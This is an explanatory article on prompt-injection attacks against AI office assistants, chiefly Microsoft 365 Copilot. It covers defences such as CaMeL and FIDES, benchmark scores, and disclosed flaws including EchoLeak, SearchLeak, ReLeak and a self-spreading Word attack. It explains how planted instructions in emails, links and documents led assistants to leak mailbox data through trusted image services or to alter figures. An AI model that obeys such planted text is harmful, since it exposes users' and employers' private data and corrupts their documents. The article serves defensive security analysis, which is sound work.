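Permissions and blocked links apply whatever the assistant has been reading. A more precise method tracks where each piece of data came from and decides what the assistant may do with it. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to summarise a supplier's report and email the summary to a manager, but the report contains a planted instruction to send the company's price list to an outside address.

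CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, divides this job between two models. One receives only the employee's request and writes a short program that opens the report, gets a summary, looks up the manager's address and sends the email. The other reads the report and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records the origin of every value, and checks each action against a set of rules. The planted instruction may fool the model that reads the report, but the program has no step that opens the price list, and that model cannot add one.

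Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow control, a long-established security technique, to agents. It labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and anything made from that data inherits the labels. For example, a note that combines a supplier's untrusted report with a confidential price list would be labeled both untrusted and confidential. FIDES checks these labels before the agent sends the note and can block it without detecting injected instructions or interpreting the text.

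These guarantees make the system less flexible. If the employee says "do whatever the supplier asks on page three", nobody can write the full program before reading page three. Labels also spread. After an hour of handling outside emails, nearly everything an agent has produced may count as untrusted, and the software has to block useful actions or keep asking the user. Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that is too loose will let the wrong data out. Microsoft has worked with other companies and research institutes on a set of design patterns that give similar guarantees, but only for specific scenarios.

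None of these measures stops a planted instruction from slanting the summary. An instruction to praise the supplier needs no forbidden file, outside link or extra tool, so the slanted summary still reaches the intended manager through the approved channel. An instruction in a CV can raise the candidate's score from a recruiter's model in the same way. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an unintended action. Data-flow controls can prevent data theft, but people who use a model to judge documents still need marking, training and detection to keep its judgements unbiased.

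### What the tests measure

Attackers who could adapt to a detector have repeatedly evaded ones that scored well on fixed tests. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge tested defences against such attackers. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user whose assistant could read the mailbox and send messages, and tried to make the assistant take an action the user had not requested. The defences included spotlighting, Prompt Shields and TaskTracker, and participants could revise an email after each failure.

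More than 800 people took part and submitted over 370,000 prompts. These totals show how much effort went into the attacks, but not how many succeeded. Microsoft released the whole collection for other researchers to use. However, the participants were adapting their prompts to other defences, so a new detector that does well on this fixed set has not been tested against attackers adapting to it.

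Fixed tests have also become too easy for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests by July. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses automatically, using self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. The company uses the results to strengthen its models before release. Outside testing remains important because a model trained against GPT-Red may resist its attacks better than attacks from people with other ideas.

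*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the most recent figures, two robustness scores that OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. The model scored 99.99% against direct injection, which tests whether a message can override instructions from a higher-ranking source. It scored 97.13% against indirect injection, where the instructions are in outside content, so this score is more relevant to document work.

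If both scores are shares of attacks resisted, the model failed well over a hundred times as often when the instruction came from outside content. The attacks in the two tests may have differed in strength, so the model may handle the two kinds of source more evenly than this suggests. A model's score also leaves out a product's other defenses, such as blocked links and user approval.

A failure rate of 2.87% would matter most when an attacker can keep trying, as anyone who knows an employee's email address can. If an attacker makes 24 independent attempts, the chance that none succeeds is 0.9713²⁴, or about 50%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an attacker learns from failed attempts and the defender may notice a pattern.

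An employer screening 10,000 résumés faces a much smaller risk. At the rate of about one hidden instruction per 1,400 résumés, roughly seven would contain one, and the model would follow 0.2 of them on average. This estimate assumes applicants' instructions are about as effective as OpenAI's test attacks. It leaves out the far more common hidden lists of skills, which contain no instructions.

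## How do attacks on office software differ from attacks on a chat window?

The damage from a planted instruction depends on whether the model obeys it and what the product lets the model read and do. A model that obeys while screening résumés can misjudge an applicant, but an assistant connected to an employee's mailbox and files can also send their contents to a stranger.

A chat window, in the plainest case, is a chatbot that works only with what its user types. Office software here means an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Outlook and Teams and searches the company's data. Attacks on the two typically differ in these ways:

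| Point of comparison | Chat window | Office software |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Usually the user | Usually an outsider who sends an email, a file or a link |
| Who is harmed | People against whom someone uses the answer | The user, the employer, and people named in the files |
| What starts the attack | The attacker's own prompt | An employee's ordinary request, or one click |
| What data the assistant can reach | What the user typed, and what the model learned in training | Emails, chats, meetings and files that the user may open |
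| How information can leave | In the answer on the screen | Through images, links, saved files or code |
| Whether it outlasts the session | Rarely, though the user can keep the answer | Yes, through saved documents, memory or background processing |
| Who could notice | The provider, which can check prompts and answers | Mainly the vendor and the company's security staff |

The best-documented office attacks are flaws that outside researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported to Microsoft.

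### The attacker is a stranger and the user is the victim

The people who tried to break Anthropic's weapons classifiers were users who wanted answers that Anthropic had forbidden. In EchoLeak, the user was the victim of an outsider. Without any access to Copilot, the outsider could send an employee an email that led Copilot to pass the employer's data to the outsider's server.

The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). It published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had repaired the flaw. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists four safeguards that failed:

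- Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions did not flag the email.
- The step that removes outside links from answers missed some of them.
- The browser's list of approved image sources included a Microsoft service that could itself contact outside servers.
- Copilot's source references, which normally tell the user which messages it has drawn on, could leave out the malicious email.

The leak could include anything in Copilot's context, such as the chat history and the emails and files it had retrieved. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious. But Microsoft accepted the report and listed the flaw in the public CVE catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw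 as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information.

The entry lists two severity scores out of 10, a critical 9.3 and a high 7.5. The lower score is based on a high impact on confidentiality and none on data integrity. Under that rating, EchoLeak could expose a company's files but not alter them. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

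A provider can close the account of a chat user who keeps attempting jailbreaks. With EchoLeak, the only account involved belonged to the victim, so the provider had no attacker's account to close.

### Ordinary work can start the attack

Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Aim showed that questions on various work topics could do this, so the trigger was normal use of the product. Companies often train staff not to open suspicious attachments, but this doesn't help when the assistant opens the message for them.

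The security company Varonis disclosed the SearchLeak attack on 15 June 2026 (Varonis, *SearchLeak*, 2026). A single click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could expose an employee's emails, meeting details, company files and login codes. The codes were the most urgent loss because they often remain valid for several minutes and can open accounts outside Microsoft's products.

Again, several safeguards failed together. Copilot's search page accepted text from the link as if the employee had typed it. A step meant to make the answer safe to display ran only after the browser had begun displaying it. The browser's restrictions on images also allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which could contact an outside server. Because the link led to microsoft.com, security tools that check links by their address would probably have let it through.

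Microsoft assigned the flaw a catalogue number, CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Its score was only 6.5, a medium rating, because the attack required a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it had no evidence of malicious use.

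EchoLeak and SearchLeak could both reach the contents of a mailbox and company files, so the gap between their severity scores (9.3 and 6.5) is a poor guide to the damage either could do. The click that SearchLeak requires may not be much of an obstacle for an employee who clicks on Microsoft links all day.

### More data within reach, and more ways out

A plain chatbot can leak only what its user has given it or what it learned in training. With Copilot, Dor Yardeni of Varonis says, the potential damage "effectively spans everything the user can access" (quoted in Underhill, 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The same flaw would therefore do far more harm in a finance director's account than in a new intern's.

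Narrower permissions would reduce the loss but would not prevent the leak. Tamilselvan (2026) points out in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* that permission to retrieve a file is not permission to disclose it outside the company. An employee may be allowed to read the payroll, and Copilot may be allowed to read it for them, but neither should send it to a stranger.

In a chat window, information normally leaks through the answer on the screen. An office assistant can also leak it by displaying images, saving files or running code. ReLeak, disclosed on 3 December 2026, is a set of three flaws that each leaked information by a different route. Simonovich (2026) published the findings in *ReLeak* for Cato AI Labs. The same research team had discovered EchoLeak as part of Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025.

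| How data could leave | What failed | When Microsoft repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | The browser's restrictions did not cover a further request by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| A file that Copilot saved to company storage | Background processing of the file could contact an outside server | 11 November 2026 |
| Code that Copilot ran | The isolation meant to block network traffic did not hold | 17 September 2026 |

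All three attacks began with an email that the employee did not need to open, and Microsoft's defences against planted instructions stopped none of them. The researchers reproduced the saved-file leak with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. They thought an automated service for inspecting links had probably sent the data out.

Microsoft's documentation described the machines running the code as cut off from inbound and outbound traffic, which the failure involving code contradicted. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. Microsoft's advisory said customers did not need to do anything because the company had made the repairs on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers.

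### The attack can continue after the conversation

An attempt to jailbreak a model usually ends when the user closes the chat window, although the user may keep the answer and misuse it later. In Cato's tests of the saved-file leak, however, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation had finished, so closing Copilot would not have stopped it.

The attack on Word could last much longer. Data scientist Håkon Måløy described it in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 28 July 2026). Hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot alter another document that it was drafting or editing, and copy the instructions into it. If a colleague later used that second document as source material, the same could happen to a third.

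Suppose a supplier's report contained hidden instructions, and an employee used it to draft a budget with Copilot. The budget might contain wrong figures and carry the instructions to the next department. Deleting the supplier's report would not stop them from spreading, because the budget could now pass them on. The next reader would also have less reason to distrust the budget, because it came from a colleague.

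Software that copies itself in this way is called a worm. Researchers had already demonstrated one in email assistants built on language models. Måløy believes the Word case is among the first public demonstrations of a worm spreading through documents during normal use of a major office product. The evidence comes from Måløy's own tests, which do not show how far the worm would spread in a real company. That would depend on how often employees reuse one another's documents as source material and how often Copilot follows and copies the instructions.

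The failed safeguard was the separation between the user's request and the source document. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack didn't need to send anything outside the company, so even perfect restrictions on links and images would not have prevented the false figures.

An attack can also persist in an assistant's memory, because false entries carry over from one conversation to the next. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, published in August 2026, describes CoSnitch, another set of flaws found by Varonis. The attack combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's persistent memory to leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its servers.

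### Who could notice?

A chat provider is well placed to notice a jailbreak because the harmful request and the answer both pass through its systems. The attacker has no reason to report it, and the people the answer might harm are not in the conversation.

An office user has good reason to report an attack but may see only a normal answer. In EchoLeak, Copilot could omit the one source that would have made the user suspicious. Varonis says a SearchLeak victim might briefly see Copilot working and then get an odd answer, but the data would already have leaked. In the saved-file version of ReLeak, the employee did not have to see or open the file that leaked the data.

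The company's security staff can look for unusual Copilot searches or outbound traffic, but the traffic may come from Microsoft's servers, where the customer cannot inspect it, and each step can resemble normal work. In the Word case, someone who knows what the figures should be is most likely to notice the problem. A colleague who receives the report later and has never seen the originals is much less likely to notice it.

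This affects how much weight to give statements that nobody exploited a flaw. Microsoft runs the service and can examine its own records, so its statements about EchoLeak and SearchLeak are useful evidence, although a search of those records might miss a leak that resembled normal traffic. Cato cannot examine the traffic of all Microsoft's customers, so its statement that it knows of no victims of ReLeak is weaker evidence.

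### How quickly Microsoft repaired the flaws

| Case | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired | Made public | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | By 4 June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Word document | 6 March 2026 | Still open when made public | 28 July 2026 | Demonstrated in tests |
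| ReLeak | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | None known to Cato |

Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) and Faisal both give the ReLeak reporting dates. Neither says which flaw Cato reported on which day, so the repair times can only be given as ranges. Microsoft took between 28 and 50 days to repair the failure in the isolated machines, and between 83 and 109 days to repair each of the other two flaws.

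When Microsoft fixes a flaw on its servers, every customer gets the fix, whereas a flaw in software on people's own computers can survive for years because many people never install the update. But until Microsoft makes the change, customers can do little except restrict or stop using the feature. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 30 million, so a delay of a few weeks can leave many people exposed.

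The Word case shows why an attack can be hard to fix completely. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and introduced a new editing experience on 3 April. Six days later, Måløy verified that this blocked the original instructions, but got the attack to work again the same day with a different task, changing financial figures. Microsoft opened a second case. On 14 July, it upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, with the newer GPT-5.6.

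Måløy first gave Microsoft 90 days before publication, then extended the period twice, once at Microsoft's request. Publishing details of a flaw that still works can help attackers. Måløy defended doing so by arguing that organisations cannot reduce a risk they do not know about, and that silence would not have protected them. The account omits the exact instructions, though Constantin notes that it explains the mechanism in detail.

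These tests do not give a success rate, so the newer models may have obeyed the instructions less often even though Måløy correctly reported that the attack worked. But a model that usually ignores false instructions is not enough for a company that wants assurance about its accounts.

### What the repairs did not change

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak flaws all got around the browser's restrictions by using a Microsoft service that the browser trusted and that could contact an outside server. EchoLeak used a Teams service, and the other two used Bing. After SearchLeak, Varonis advised security teams to review every trusted service able to make such requests. Cato reported the Bing flaw in ReLeak within about two months.

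SearchLeak and ReLeak both used Bing, though it is unclear from the accounts whether they used the same feature. The recurrence suggests that Microsoft closed the routes researchers had reported without removing the wider weakness. Cato, quoted by Faisal, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

Removing every such route would still leave the combination that makes the attacks possible. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's post of the same name, Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. Willison had already seen similar leaks in a dozen other products, so the problem is not peculiar to Microsoft. Google also removes links and asks for user confirmation in its Workspace products to guard against these routes.

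Ravia describes the mixing of outside text and private data as a failure of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. An email from outside the company should not be able to direct the assistant to confidential files. But users often want the assistant to use outside text and private data together, as when an employee asks Copilot to answer a customer's email using the current price list. Prohibiting this would make the system safer, but would also prevent it from doing one of the main jobs people buy it for.

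Data-flow controls offer a compromise, since they could let Copilot draft the reply but stop it from sending the price list anywhere else. They would not help in the Word case, where the harm is in the draft itself.

The series is also a poor measure of how often Copilot fails, because researchers publish the attacks that work and nobody has published a matching count of those that Microsoft's defences stopped. EchoLeak had to pass several safeguards, and many simpler attempts may have failed at one of them. The disclosures of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and an earlier flaw called Reprompt span a year, not six months as The Next Web says. That is a less alarming pace, though Måløy's report, CoSnitch and ReLeak all followed within the next six months.

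New routes may also be getting easier to find. According to Pixel Magazine, Cato used AI agents to search systematically for weaknesses and refine the ReLeak attacks. Microsoft can test features this way before releasing them, but attackers can use the same method and need only one route that Microsoft has missed.

### Microsoft's reply and the case for layers

Microsoft responded to the leaks by repairing its servers and publishing catalogue entries. In the Word case, its product teams also worked with Måløy on the analysis and both attempted repairs. A month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft described its general approach, which is to limit the harm when a planted instruction gets through.

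Each service needs its own limit, because even a deterministic defence depends heavily on its scope. ReLeak shows this with a browser rule, which can reliably stop the browser from loading an image from an unapproved address but cannot control what Bing does next. Tamilselvan makes the same point about the other exits, noting that browser restrictions cannot govern a document scanner and a classifier for planted instructions cannot enforce a network block.

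Layered safeguards also provide less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose four safeguards each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four (0.1⁴). But someone who designs an attack with all four in mind can do much better than that, as Aim did with EchoLeak.

There is still a strong case for layered defenses, because neither detection nor permissions are enough alone. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, recommends separating the parts of the prompt, filtering inputs and outputs better, and restricting access according to where text came from. It also recommends strict browser rules, least privilege, and continual testing by people trying to break the system.

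Some of these layers belong to Microsoft, and others are available to its customers:

| Layer | Who can apply it | What it would do in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treat text from links and outside files as untrusted | Microsoft | Make Copilot less likely to obey it |
| Make an answer safe before displaying any of it | Microsoft | Close the timing gap in SearchLeak |
| Block outbound traffic at the network | Microsoft | Stop code from sending data out, as it did in ReLeak |
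| Limit permissions and label sensitive files | The customer | Reduce what a leak can contain |
| Monitor Copilot's searches | The customer | Help staff find an attack, possibly after the data has gone |
| Check important figures against their source | The user | Catch false numbers in the Word case |

Måløy advises users to review outside documents before giving them to Copilot and to review the results before sharing them. Reviewing the results is probably more useful, because a person will not see hidden text when reading the source document on the screen but may notice a wrong figure when comparing the new budget with the accounts.

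A hidden-text detector could also run whenever Copilot saves a file, and the system could hold flagged files for review. This would not correct the false figures, but it might stop the hidden text from spreading to other files.

### Where the contrast blurs

The comparison is most accurate for a chatbot that can access only the conversation. Many chat assistants now read uploaded files, search the web, connect to email and remember earlier chats. People who use these features face many of the same risks as users of office software.

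Varonis found that an attack called Reprompt could take personal data from Copilot Personal, the consumer version of the assistant, after one click on a link. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the data included the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Reprompt involved no company network, but as in the office cases, the user was the victim and the attack continued after the chat was closed. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026.

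An outside attacker can take over the user's side of the chat. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack from the security company Rubrik that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send more prompts in the user's session, read the answers, and use them to choose the next prompt. This let the attacker adapt as a jailbreaker does, instead of preparing everything in advance as an email attacker normally must. A defence that only checks the document for a complete set of harmful instructions might miss what the attacker asks later.

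SearchLeak is also hard to classify. A third party wrote the instructions, as in indirect prompt injection, but Copilot received them as the user's own search request. Marking emails and attachments as untrusted would therefore probably not have helped. The system would have needed to detect that the words came from a link and not from the employee.

Pasting text into a chat window can create a similar problem even when the software has no flaw. Suppose an employee pastes in a supplier's letter and asks for a translation, unaware that the letter contains instructions to the model. The employee entered the text, as the user does in a jailbreak, but the supplier is the attacker. If a filter flags the message, the chat provider's records may make the employee look responsible. The provider should at least consider where the text came from before it penalises the employee's account.

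The user can also be the attacker in office software, where the assistant has access to company data. An employee might use Copilot to look for confidential files to sell, or ask it to polish a threatening letter. Permissions limit which files the employee can find, but they don't prevent Copilot from helping with the letter. For that, the company would need the same kind of content filter as a chat provider.
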